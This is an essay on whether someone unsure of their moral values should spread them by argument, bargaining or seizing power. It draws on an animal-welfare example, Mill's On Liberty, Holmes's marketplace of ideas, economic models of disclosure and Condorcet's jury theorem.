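# Persuasion and Open Debate as a Way to Spread Values One Believes Correct

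## The choice facing someone who may be wrong about values

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or values by giving reasons that the person can examine and reject. It becomes open deliberation when every side can argue and respond, and any participant might change their mind. People who want their moral values to spread can also bargain with those who disagree, or take enough power to act without their agreement.

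Whether a person should spread values by argument or by force depends partly on how likely the values are to be right, and few people who hold a moral view strongly can rule out being wrong. Philosophers use the term fallibilism for the view that any of our beliefs, including moral ones, may be wrong. Defenders of free speech have long held that true or better views tend to win when views compete freely, a claim known as the marketplace of ideas. If the claim holds for values, someone who may be mistaken has a practical reason to prefer argument to force, because argument will spread right values further than wrong ones.

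### An advocate for animals

A woman may believe that the suffering of farm animals matters far more than most people think. If she is right, the wrong being done to them is very large. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, puts the number of chickens slaughtered at about 200 million a day.

She also has grounds for doubt. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covers the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One question was whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both is permissible, 26% that eating products such as milk and eggs is permissible but eating meat is not, and 18% that neither is. (Respondents could endorse more than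 one answer.) This is not quite her question, since someone may think that animals matter a great deal and still see nothing wrong with a well-run dairy farm. But nearly half of a group trained in moral argument would reject her practical conclusion.

Her cause faces the further difficulty that chickens cannot campaign for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in the Forethought essay that past victims of discrimination made much of their progress by arguing, protesting and striking on their own behalf. Any debate about chickens is instead between their human advocates and people who eat them.

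### Persuasion, manipulation, bargaining and seizure

The advocate persuades when she shows a colleague the evidence that hens feel pain, explains why she thinks pain matters whoever feels it, and listens to the reply. The colleague can check the evidence, find a flaw in the argument, and continue to eat chicken.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or going around a person's reasoning. She would manipulate the colleague if she exaggerated the health risks of meat, or if she sulked every time he ordered it. Philosophers have not settled on one definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts most existing accounts into three families. Some accounts say manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Others treat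 it as trickery, which leads the target into a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. A third family treats it as pressure that makes refusal unpleasant without making it unreasonable. Nagging is hard to explain as trickery, because a nagging teenager hides nothing, and misdirection is hard to explain as pressure. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers both cases but leaves unexplained what they have in common.

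The border between manipulation and persuasion is blurred too. Suppose the advocate shows her colleague film from a slaughterhouse. The film works on his feelings, but so do graphic pictures of what smoking does, and according to the encyclopedia entry those are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. On Robert Noggle's 1996 account, an influence is manipulative if it aims to produce a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the proper standard for it. Horror may be the fitting response to an ordinary slaughterhouse, but if she passed off film of the worst one in the country as typical, it would produce a horror that the facts do not support.

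Bargaining is getting part of what one's values favour by trading or compromising with people who hold different values. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, described an arrangement with a vegan friend who missed cheese. Kaufman sometimes passed up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend had some cheese. Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), gave the name "moral trade" to exchanges that leave both parties feeling that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Neither has to change the other's mind. The advocate could make a similar trade on a larger scale by paying a shop to discount its alternatives to meat. But bargaining can be abused. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless the advocate pays, and whether or not she paid, she would probably think the world worse than if that person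 had never turned up.

Seizure is taking enough power to put one's values into effect without others' agreement. On a small scale, an advocate might get control of the office canteen and take meat off the menu, whatever the staff think. On a large scale, a group might stage a coup and ban livestock farming. Gaining influence is not always seizure. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that movements such as women's suffrage and civil rights had to build up influence for decades before they could change much. Passing a law that people dislike is not always seizure either. A ban on factory farming would bind the farmers who voted against it, but they might still have good reason to accept the vote.

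### Legitimacy, robustness and lock-in

An outcome is legitimate, in the sense used here, if those affected have good reason to accept how it came about. The sociologist Max Weber instead used the word for people's actual belief in an authority. The distinction matters here because, in Weber's sense, a clever enough manipulator could make her own rule legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) discusses both Weber's view and that of John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse.

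A legitimate outcome can still be unjust. Rawls accepted this but thought that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit disagrees, arguing that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just social order in the wrong way. If Pettit is right, the staff could have a fair complaint even if the canteen without meat serves exactly the food it should. The advocate can offer the partial reply that the animals are affected more than anyone and have never had a say in any procedure.

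Robustness covers both whether an outcome lasts when power shifts and whether people can correct it if it was a mistake. These can conflict. For example, a canteen rule that the next manager can easily drop is easy to correct but unlikely to last. The record is mixed on whether values people adopt through argument outlast values forced on them. Force can begin a change that later generations sincerely accept. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the embrace of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

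Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions hold for a very long time and can hardly be changed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill observes that the people in charge of a locked-in society might be able to change it but never do so. Past rulers died and could not fix what the next generation would think. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted from their purpose.

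For someone who may be wrong about values, lock-in is the worst way to succeed, because it prevents later correction. One precaution is to give major laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill recommends clauses that require later generations to renew such laws or let them lapse.

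### What "correct values" can mean

Moral realists, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Realism*, think that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Many add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. On that view, the advocate's belief about animals is like the belief that a certain diamond consists of carbon, in that everyone could be mistaken about it. The encyclopedia's entry *Moral Anti-Realism* describes several ways to deny this view. Some anti-realists think that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths, while others think that they are but that none of them are true. A third group thinks that moral facts exist but depend on us, as the diamond's price does, and its members can still speak of mistaken values. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses the view that you should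 value what an idealized version of you would value, so that "correct" means roughly what you would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith has leaned towards this view but doubts that it supplies an authoritative standard. In the PhilPapers results, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism.

If realists are right, debate can aim at one correct view for everyone, though MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this view might strike most people as alien and leave them unmoved. If correctness depends on each person's own reflection, the advocate and her colleague might both reason without error and still disagree. Moral convergence, in which people who start from different values come to share the same ones after reflection, would then be less likely. The advocate can be wrong in either case, because hens may feel less than she supposes, or she may care about them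 in a way she would not endorse after longer thought.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the advocate gives herself a 30% chance of being right. If she tries to seize power, she succeeds half the time, whether or not she is right. If she debates, she succeeds 40% of the time when her values are right and 10% when they are wrong.

| | Her values prevail and are right | Her values prevail and are wrong | Her values do not prevail |
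|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 30% × 50% = 15% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 50% |
| Debate | 30% × 40% = 12% | 70% × 10% = 7% | 81% |

Seizure gives right values a slightly better chance of prevailing than debate does, but it makes wrong values five times as likely to prevail. Winning by force also gives her no evidence that her values are right, because she is right in 30% of the cases where she succeeds, the same as before. When she wins a debate, she is right in 12 out of 19 cases, or about 63%.

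This difference comes entirely from the gap between 40% and 10%. If debate succeeded 25% of the time for right and wrong values alike, she would have a 7.5% chance of spreading right values and a 17.5% chance of spreading wrong ones. A victory would be no more likely to favor right values than one won by seizure, and she would win half as often. If the 40% and 10% were swapped, she would be right in only about one victory in ten. MacAskill has such a gap in mind when he recommends gaining influence by means "where success is correlated with being right", such as public argument. An asymmetric technique is a way of persuading people that works better for true claims than for false ones. The truth advantage is the measured gap between a persuader's success when arguing for the truth and when arguing for a falsehood.

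The case for debate also depends on how much she doubts her own values. If a right outcome scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an unsettled one 0, and *p* is her chance of being right, then seizure is worth 0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) and debate is worth 0.4*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.3, seizure is worth −0.2 and debate 0.05. The two are equal at *p* = 0.8, and seizure is better above that. If a wrong outcome is twice as bad as a right one is good, the threshold rises to about 0.89. If a wrong outcome did no harm, seizure would be better at any *p* above 0.

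These calculations therefore give a sufficiently confident advocate no reason for restraint, and people become confident easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that people with unusual values should mainly seek power for themselves. MacAskill adds that anyone who does gain power should doubt whether they will use it as nobly as they now expect.

Debate leaves the matter open in the other 81% of cases, and the advocate can try again. Right values would fail to win the debate 60% of the time and wrong ones 90%, so after one failure she should lower her confidence that her values are right from 30% to about 22%. A failed coup would give her no such reason to lower it. Over two rounds of debate at the same odds, the chance that her values are right and prevail is 19%, already higher than with seizure, and the chance that they are wrong and prevail is 13%.

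But if no victory could be undone, further rounds would reduce the benefit of debate. By the seventh round, wrong values would have prevailed 37% of the time, slightly more often than with a single attempt at seizure. Debate keeps its advantage only if people can reopen a question after one side has won. Waiting also does harm, which the scoring above counts as zero. At 200 million chickens killed a day, about 73 billion would be killed during another year of debate.

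Real debates about values may not have a gap like the one between 40% and 10%. Wrong values may be more comfortable to hold, or have better speakers. The following cases test whether the gap exists. They include John Stuart Mill's defence of hearing one's opponents, experiments with AI persuaders, and the British campaign against slavery. Another is a proposal to give debate far more time than it has ever had, through a "long reflection" in which humanity would first make itself safe and then put off irreversible decisions while it works out what is valuable.

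## Mill's argument that even people who are right need opponents

In the worked example, debate helped the advocate only because it spread right values further than wrong ones. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought debate would also benefit her even if she was already right. He argued this in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which defends the freedom to hold and express any opinion. Mill expected constitutional governments to censor mainly when the public wanted them to, so he aimed his argument at majorities as much as at rulers. If everyone but one person agreed, he wrote, they would have no more right to silence the dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence them.

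### Four grounds for hearing an opinion

Mill sums up his case in four grounds. The first is that an opinion people want to silence may be true. His examples are persecutors who were sincere and, by the standards of their time, good. The Athenians who condemned Socrates honestly thought him guilty. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whose writings Mill ranked as the finest ethical work of the ancient world, persecuted Christians because he believed their religion would dissolve society. Mill advises anyone who wants to punish an opinion to first ask whether they are wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

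Mill's second reason is that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. He thought this was the most common case. In the eighteenth century, he says, educated people admired civilisation too much, and Rousseau attacked it too fiercely. Prevailing opinion was closer to the truth than Rousseau was, but it missed his point about the worth of a simple life. Similarly, the advocate's colleague might be wrong to eat chicken but right that the advocate has ignored what a ban would cost poor families.

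In his third argument, Mill supposes that the accepted opinion is the whole truth. If nobody contests it, he argues, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it. "He who knows only his own side of the case," he writes, "knows little of that." He thinks people need to hear the other side from those who believe it and argue for it as well as they can, not just from their own teachers' summaries. Mill exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. He also warns that people who have never had to defend a belief tend to drop it at the first plausible objection.

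The fourth ground is that the meaning of an uncontested belief fades. Mill's example is the Christians of his own day, who said that the poor are blessed and that they should give their coat to whoever takes their cloak. He thought them sincere, but he doubted that one in a thousand judged his own conduct by such maxims. The early Christians, who had to defend their faith against enemies, had felt its meaning much more strongly. People in a country where everyone agreed that cruelty to animals is wrong could likewise fail to apply that belief to their own conduct, for example by continuing to buy the cheapest chicken.

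Mill argues that debate corrects people who are wrong, wholly or in part, and gives people who are right a firmer grasp of why their belief is true and what it requires of them. The second benefit gives the very confident advocate, who had no reason for restraint in the earlier calculation, a reason to want opponents even if she could be certain she was right. This reason does not rule out seizure, however, because she could take meat off the canteen menu by force and still leave the staff free to argue about it.

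Mill expects debate to benefit calmer bystanders more than the people arguing, because bystanders hear both sides and have less at stake. He admits that free discussion often makes sectarians worse, since they reject a truth more violently when an enemy proclaims it. On this view, the advocate should judge a debate by its effect on the audience and should not be discouraged if she fails to persuade her opponent.

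### What Mill meant by infallibility

Mill's most famous charge is that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility. He means that the censor decides a question for other people without letting them hear what can be said on the other side. Mill doesn't object to feeling sure, and his charge applies even to a censor who readily admits that he makes mistakes.

Mill then considers the objection that governments should be free to ban opinions they have good reason to think false and harmful, since they already act on fallible judgment in other matters. They have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Mill answers that censorship destroys the reason for trusting the judgment behind it. He says we may rely on a belief because people have had every chance to refute it and have failed, but we may not assume it is true in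 order to stop them from trying. Even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter of *Mill on Liberty* (1980) reproduced on The Victorian Web, distinguishes two of Mill's arguments that are easily confused. The first is that a censor may suppress a truth by mistake. The second applies even when the suppressed opinion is false, because without free discussion nobody has rational grounds for believing that it is false.

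To illustrate the second argument with made-up numbers, suppose the advocate again gives her view a 30% chance of being right. A year of open argument would turn up a seemingly fatal objection 70% of the time if the view is wrong, and 10% of the time if it is right. If no such objection appears, she can raise her confidence to about 56%. If she has silenced her critics, none will appear whether she is right or wrong, so her confidence should stay at 30%.

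The year only counts as a test if critics can speak, and Mill thought the absence of censorship laws did not guarantee this. In the England of his time, he wrote, social stigma kept people quiet more effectively than the courts did. For anyone whose living depended on the good will of others, losing that living was as serious a threat as prison. As a result, heretical opinions neither spread nor died out, because the public never examined them. If the advocate's colleagues agree with her because they fear for their jobs, their agreement is not evidence that she is right about chickens.

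### Truth against persecution

Some defenders of persecution argued that it does no lasting harm. Mill attributes to Samuel Johnson the view that persecution is an ordeal which truth always passes, and calls it a pleasant falsehood. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. They later rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy and Flanders, and he thought they would probably have done so in England if Queen Mary had lived longer. Mill argues that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, so enough punishment will usually stop either from spreading.

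Mill allows truth one advantage, which is that people can rediscover it. Persecutors may extinguish a true opinion many times, but over the ages someone will generally find it again, until it reappears when circumstances let it grow too strong to suppress. Whether truth wins when both sides are free to speak is a separate question. This is little comfort to an advocate whose cause concerns animals alive now. The advantage also depends on persecution lapsing from time to time, which might never happen under a locked-in regime.

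Mill thought persecution worked all too well, so his case against it does not rest on the separate argument that force cannot change what people believe. John Locke held that only "light and evidence" can do that, and Mill's follower John Morley thought that penalties could no more alter a man's moral opinions than his knowledge that snow is white. Ten doubts this, citing modern propaganda and Pascal's advice that an unbeliever who acts as if he believed can work his way into real faith. The Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy under federal pressure also suggests that force can change beliefs, at least over several generations.

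### Peirce and Popper on how people settle beliefs

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), gave a different reason for thinking that beliefs held by force are unstable. He saw inquiry as a struggle to end the irritation of doubt, and compared four ways of doing so.

A person who uses the method of tenacity clings to what he already thinks and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Under the method of authority, a state or church teaches one doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to doubt it and punishes dissenters. Under what Peirce called the *a priori* method, people talk freely and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Under the method of science, people base their beliefs on something outside human opinion, so anyone who investigates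 for long enough will reach the same conclusion.

Peirce argued that tenacity fails because people live together. A man who meets others who disagree with him will sooner or later suspect that their opinions are as good as his. Authority has the same problem on a larger scale. No institution can regulate every opinion, and some of its subjects will notice that people in other countries and centuries have believed quite different things. They will see that they hold their own beliefs only by accident of upbringing. Mill had already observed that the same causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

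Peirce expected authority always to govern most of mankind, and he wrote that only geological epochs have outlasted some organised faiths. The doubt he describes depends on contact with people who think differently, so a regime that ruled everywhere and controlled the history books would remove most of the occasions for it. Peirce therefore gives advocates who may be wrong some hope that people will eventually question a mistaken doctrine imposed in one country, but much less hope if the whole world has adopted it.

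The philosopher of science Karl Popper based his theory of knowledge on criticism. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper concluded that people learn by making bold guesses and trying hard to refute them. He took a similar approach to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he thought the question of how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed was more important than who should rule. Mill wanted opponents partly for the sake of understanding, while Popper wanted them mainly because they find mistakes. In a later addendum to the book, he held that people can learn about standards as well as facts from criticism.

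### Stephen's objection

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who later became a judge, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Mill had argued that people who suppress an opinion assume they are infallible. Stephen replied that they need only judge that the opinion will probably do more harm than suppressing it would, and that fallible people make judgments like that whenever they pass a law. Mill had raised a similar objection himself, but his answer did not satisfy Stephen.

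The objection fits Stephen's wider view of liberty. In *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (Liberty Fund, 1993), a foreword to Stephen's book, Stuart Warner explains that Stephen valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society. Stephen rejected any simple principle for deciding in advance which liberties to protect, and preferred to weigh compulsion against liberty case by case. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was largely unflattering about the book in his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), but he thought Stephen had found the right arguments against Mill, who in *On Liberty* seemed to forget the limits of the utilitarian method and tried to lay down absolute rules.

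Mill opposes banning an opinion as harmful, whether or not it is false, because its harmfulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs discussion as much as any other. He adds that the truth of a belief is part of its usefulness, so nobody can settle whether it is harmful without being free to discuss whether it is true.

Ten thinks that the second part of this reply goes too far. Suppose the law forbids people in a tense city from saying that members of some race are all incurably stupid, because saying so will start a riot. People can still argue freely about whether there will be a riot, and one may well follow whether or not the insult is true. Stephen therefore seems to be right that a government can restrict an opinion in some circumstances, leave its reasons open to challenge, and claim no infallibility.

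Mill accepted some restrictions of this kind. He would let a newspaper print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but would allow the authorities to stop a man from saying so to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house. Ten quotes a critic, Watkins, who asks whether Mill would then also have to suppress the scientific papers that made the atom bomb possible, since they led to far more damage than any speech to a crowd. Ten would count only immediate harm, because predictions about the distant future are unreliable and because distant harm leaves time to argue against the dangerous idea. A state that could ban opinions for their long-run effects could also easily make a respectable case against almost any new one, since new ideas usually look dangerous to most people. The advocate's own view would be an obvious target, because its success would put many farmers out of business.

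Stephen and Mill also wanted different things from belief. In a passage Ten quotes, Stephen wrote that if all men could be brought to hold true opinions without too great a sacrifice, it would be "the greatest of all intellectual blessings". Mill wanted people to know the truth, which for him included understanding the reasons for it and being willing to revise it. Someone who cares only that people hold true beliefs has no objection in principle to indoctrination that works. The advocate may be on both sides, since she would like her colleague to understand why a hen's pain matters, but his understanding makes no difference to the hen.

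### Whether moral views face the same test

Mill's argument depends on open debate exposing mistakes. An astronomer with a false theory will eventually predict something that doesn't happen. It is harder to say what would expose a mistake in the belief that a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. If nothing would, the belief's survival under criticism is poor evidence for it.

Part of the answer is that moral views usually rest on factual ones. Whether hens feel pain, and how much, is a question for biology. Mill thought people correct their errors through both experience and discussion, and that they need discussion to show what the experience means. Argument can also show that two of a person's moral beliefs conflict. If the colleague thinks it wrong to starve a dog for fun, he has to explain why the treatment of a hen is different.

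Mill thought that morals need debate more than the sciences do. He says that on moral and political subjects, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling what seems to support rival opinions. That is a good reason to listen to people who hold those opinions, but it does not show that listening will sort true moral views from false ones.

Peirce doubted that free conversation could do so. He compared the *a priori* method to the development of taste, which is always partly a matter of fashion. In his example, a man under no government pressure consults his conscience and concludes that polygamy is wrong. He then learns that Hindus, whose culture is as high as his own, resist Christianity chiefly because they think Christians treat women immorally. He has to admit that accidents of upbringing have shaped his conscience as much as theirs. Peirce's remedy was to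 let facts independent of anyone's opinion settle the matter. Moral realists can use this remedy only if they can explain how such facts affect people's beliefs.

This objection narrows the gap between the two chances of refutation in the earlier calculation. A year of argument might turn up a seemingly fatal objection to a wrong moral view only 20% of the time, and to a right one 10% of the time, as before. If so, an advocate whose view survived the year would become only slightly more confident in it, going from 30% to about 33%. That is still better than silence, but it would hardly justify imposing her view on anyone.

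The objection is weaker if "correct" means what a person would endorse on reflection. Considering the best opposing arguments is then a direct way to find out whether a view is correct, though only for the person who considers them.

### The cost of reopening settled questions

Some moral questions look settled. Few people now want a serious debate about whether slavery is wrong, and there are reasons not to hold one. It would take time from questions that are still open, and it might persuade somebody that slavery is acceptable. Descendants of slaves would also be asked to listen to arguments about whether their ancestors were rightly owned. Peirce did not favor censorship, but he saw no point in arguing once everyone is convinced, because discussion cannot advance without real doubt.

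Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved, and thought that one could almost measure human well-being by the number and weight of the truths that nobody contests any longer. He considered the loss of opponents a real drawback, but not one that outweighs the benefit of general agreement. He never proposed keeping anyone in error to keep the rest alert. He argued that if dissenters exist, the majority should let them speak and be grateful to them for doing work that it would otherwise have to do itself.

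The drawbacks of open debate also depend on where and how people speak. Ten would let the police stop white racists from marching with placards through a mainly non-white neighbourhood, but would permit the same opinions in a book unless they could be shown to cause definite harm, such as assaults or unlawful discrimination. This spares people the confrontation, but they would still know that the book is on sale.

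Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute for opponents when a truth no longer had any. He admired Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates shows people that they do not understand what they claim to believe, and the disputations of medieval universities, which made students state the opposing case before they answered it. A class today could argue for slavery as an exercise and learn a good deal about why it was wrong, with little harm to anyone outside the room. But the exercise would be second best by Mill's own standard, because he insisted that people need to hear objections from someone who believes them.

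## Holmes's market of ideas and the conditions under which truth wins

Mill thought that enough persecution could defeat the truth, which leaves open whether truth wins when both sides can speak freely. The most quoted claim that it does comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919).

In 1918 a group of radical Jewish immigrants in New York distributed two leaflets denouncing the American war effort. Prosecutors charged them under the Sedition Act, and some received sentences of 20 years, according to the Jack Miller Center's *Abrams v. United States*. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the convictions. Holmes, joined by Louis Brandeis, wrote in dissent that the defendants had as much right to publish the leaflets as the government had to publish the Constitution.

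Holmes granted that persecution is "perfectly logical" for people who doubt neither their premises nor their power. But time has overturned many beliefs that people once fought for, and he hoped anyone who noticed this would come to prefer "free trade in ideas". He thought the best test of a belief's truth was its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Holmes called this the theory of the American Constitution and an experiment. He would still have let the government stop speech that threatened harm too immediate for the country to wait. Later judges turned his image into the phrase "marketplace of ideas".

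Ingber (1984), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, traces the market metaphor back to Mill and the poet John Milton. A 1643 law required printers to get a licence for each book, and Milton asked Parliament to reconsider it in *Areopagitica* (1644). "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse," he wrote, "in a free and open encounter?" But he refused to tolerate Catholicism, and by 1649, according to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, he was censoring books before publication as part of his work for the new republican government.

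### Two readings of the claim

On one reading of Holmes, true views tend to beat false ones in open competition. On another, competition may be a poor way to find the truth, but people have no reason to trust any official to judge better. Milton also argued for this more modest view, pointing out that a licenser's job obliges him to pass only what people already accept.

If true views tend to win, the animal advocate's victory in a debate is evidence that she is right, as in the worked example. On the other reading, officials are merely no better than the market at identifying true views. She should then leave her critics free to speak, but right and wrong values might win equally often, in which case her victory would not be evidence that she is right.

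Even the modest view has exceptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Freedom from the Marketplace of Speech* points out that judges do not let everyone who wants to speak testify. American rules of evidence also let a judge exclude relevant evidence that is much more likely to mislead the jury than to inform it. If these rules work, an authority can sometimes improve on open competition. But a judge controls only one trial, and the losing side can appeal, whereas a censor of public debate about farming would answer to a government that farmers help to elect.

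Holmes may have meant neither of these things. In a 1918 article, *Natural Law*, he recalled saying in his youth that truth was the majority vote of the nation that could beat all the others. If truth is whatever prevails, any view that wins is true by definition, whether it wins through debate or through a coup. Someone who wonders whether her values are right needs a standard that a winning view could fail to meet.

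### Why a free market need not produce the most truth

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, ask whether economic theory supports the stronger reading, which they state as the claim that people will hold more true beliefs in total if only market forces regulate speech than if governments or private bodies regulate it too. They define truth as agreement with the facts, so popularity cannot make a claim true. They conclude that the claim about markets fails, partly because it rests on a misunderstanding of what competitive markets maximise.

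In economic theory, a perfectly competitive market reaches a point where nobody can become better off, by their own judgment, without making someone else worse off. Such a market supplies truth, gossip and flattery in whatever amounts people will pay for. If readers prefer to hear that hens are happy, a perfectly competitive press will publish stories saying so, whether or not they are true.

Real markets in speech also fall short of perfect competition. Unlike a kettle, which buyers can soon test, a newspaper is bought without knowing what it will report, and readers may still be unable to tell afterwards whether the report is true, as Goldman and Cox point out. They cite the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the quality of the cars for sale falls. Careful reporting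 could suffer in the same way because it costs more than making stories up. A reporter who spends a year investigating farms also earns only part of what the story is worth, because rivals can repeat it for free.

Corrections do not reliably undo the damage done by a published error. Goldman and Cox mention research on physics journals in which error notices did not seem very effective at stopping a mistake from spreading, even though physicists have more interest than most readers in getting the facts right.

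Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, observes that the laws on mail fraud and the sale of shares control information more tightly in ordinary markets than elsewhere because legislators assume that these markets are particularly bad at finding the truth.

None of this shows that a regulator would do better. Goldman and Cox offer cases in which regulation seems to promote true belief, but they concede that most of these cases are debatable and that the state may be incompetent or have its own interest in the outcome. Their argument therefore weakens the strong reading of Holmes much more than it weakens the modest one.

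### Opposed parties with evidence that others can check

Goldman and Cox also compare the free market in speech with an adversarial system such as a trial, where two sides with opposed interests address the same judge or jury. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) had already analysed such contests in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asking when a decision maker can learn the facts from people with a stake in the decision. In their model, the interested parties can withhold what they know but cannot lie, because the decision maker can check whatever they disclose.

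A single interested party may be enough for the truth to come out if the listener is sceptical. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, gives the example of a seller who says that a food has "not more than 30% fat". A sceptical buyer assumes that it has exactly 30%, so a seller with a leaner product gains by giving the real figure. Suppose that conditions on an egg farm may be good, fair or poor, and that buyers assume the worst that any vague claim allows. A farm with good conditions will say so. A farm with fair conditions will then say so too, because buyers would otherwise assume its conditions were poor. Only farms with poor conditions lose nothing by staying silent, so buyers can infer that a silent farm has poor conditions. Economists call this unravelling.

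Such a buyer has to know what the seller wants and what the seller could have disclosed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties does not generally make up for a listener's lack of this knowledge or sophistication, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the advocate and a farmers' association have the same 40 studies of hens, and a newspaper reader believes any evidence he can check and infers nothing from silence. The advocate publishes the studies that make the hens' lives look bad, the association publishes the rest, and the reader sees all 40. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition for this outcome, which is that someone must want the facts known, whatever they are.

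Disclosure also has to be easy. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when publishing evidence takes effort or money, adding a second party can leave the listener worse off, even if that party opposes the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advocate has a study that would make the public 60% confident that hens suffer badly. If she withholds it, the public will be 50% confident. Publishing gains her 10 percentage points, and she thinks any gain above 8 is worth the effort, so she publishes.

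Then the farmers' association announces that it will speak too. The public will allow for its bias, and the advocate believes her own study, so she expects the association's evidence to bring people closer to her view on average, perhaps from 50% to 54%. Publishing would now gain her only 6 points, so she decides not to publish.

The effect reverses when parties are penalized for concealing information. Each additional party then leads the others to disclose more, and the listener always benefits. Governments can impose such penalties, as the American road-safety agency did in 2015 when it fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

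Gentzkow and Kamenica describe another way competition can fail. In their example, two companies each make a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, and each can test only its own. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them.

If neither company runs tests, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, because many patients learn that the tested drug will not help them and buy the untested one instead. If both run tests, each sells to 34%. Each company therefore sells more by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests and patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would both run the tests.

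The outcome changes if each company can test the other's drug, since each then gains by exposing its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that if each party alone could reveal as much information as all of them together, competition never leaves people less informed than collusion would. They assume that information costs nothing to produce, that everyone sees all of it, and that nobody starts with private knowledge. They also assume that the parties act at the same time and that none of them can obscure a rival's findings by adding useless messages.

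*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) reports a laboratory test in which one adviser gained if a third player guessed red and another gained if that player guessed blue. In theory, these directly opposed interests should have led the advisers to reveal all the information. They revealed more than a single adviser had, and the guesser earned more, but some information stayed hidden.

### Which conditions fail for moral claims

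These results apply fairly well to the factual parts of a moral dispute. An inspector can measure how much room a hen has, and a court can punish a farm that lies about it. Goldman and Cox stress that unravelling works only where people can verify disclosures and punish lies, and they doubt that these conditions are common. Basic moral claims meet neither condition. No inspector can check, for example, whether a hen's pain matters as much as a person's.

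There may also be nobody who wants the truth known. If the correct moral view would require everyone in the debate to give something up, none of them has a selfish reason to raise it. Chickens have the advocate, but a group that could not speak for itself and that nobody cared about would have no one to disclose the evidence in its favour.

The buyers, judges and patients in these models have fixed aims and want facts that help them achieve those aims. But a debate about values is partly about what the listener's aims should be. The advocate's colleague may not want to learn that he should stop eating chicken, and he can't use his existing aims to decide whether to replace them.

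Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fits moral debate better. Everyone in a moral debate can criticise everyone else's views without a laboratory, unlike drug companies that can test only their own products. But not everyone can gather evidence about farms, because the owner decides who may film in the barn. The assumption that nobody can bury a rival's message is also unrealistic when one side has far more money for advertising.

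### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

Another argument for trusting the public relies on numbers instead of on rival interests. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

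P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 84%
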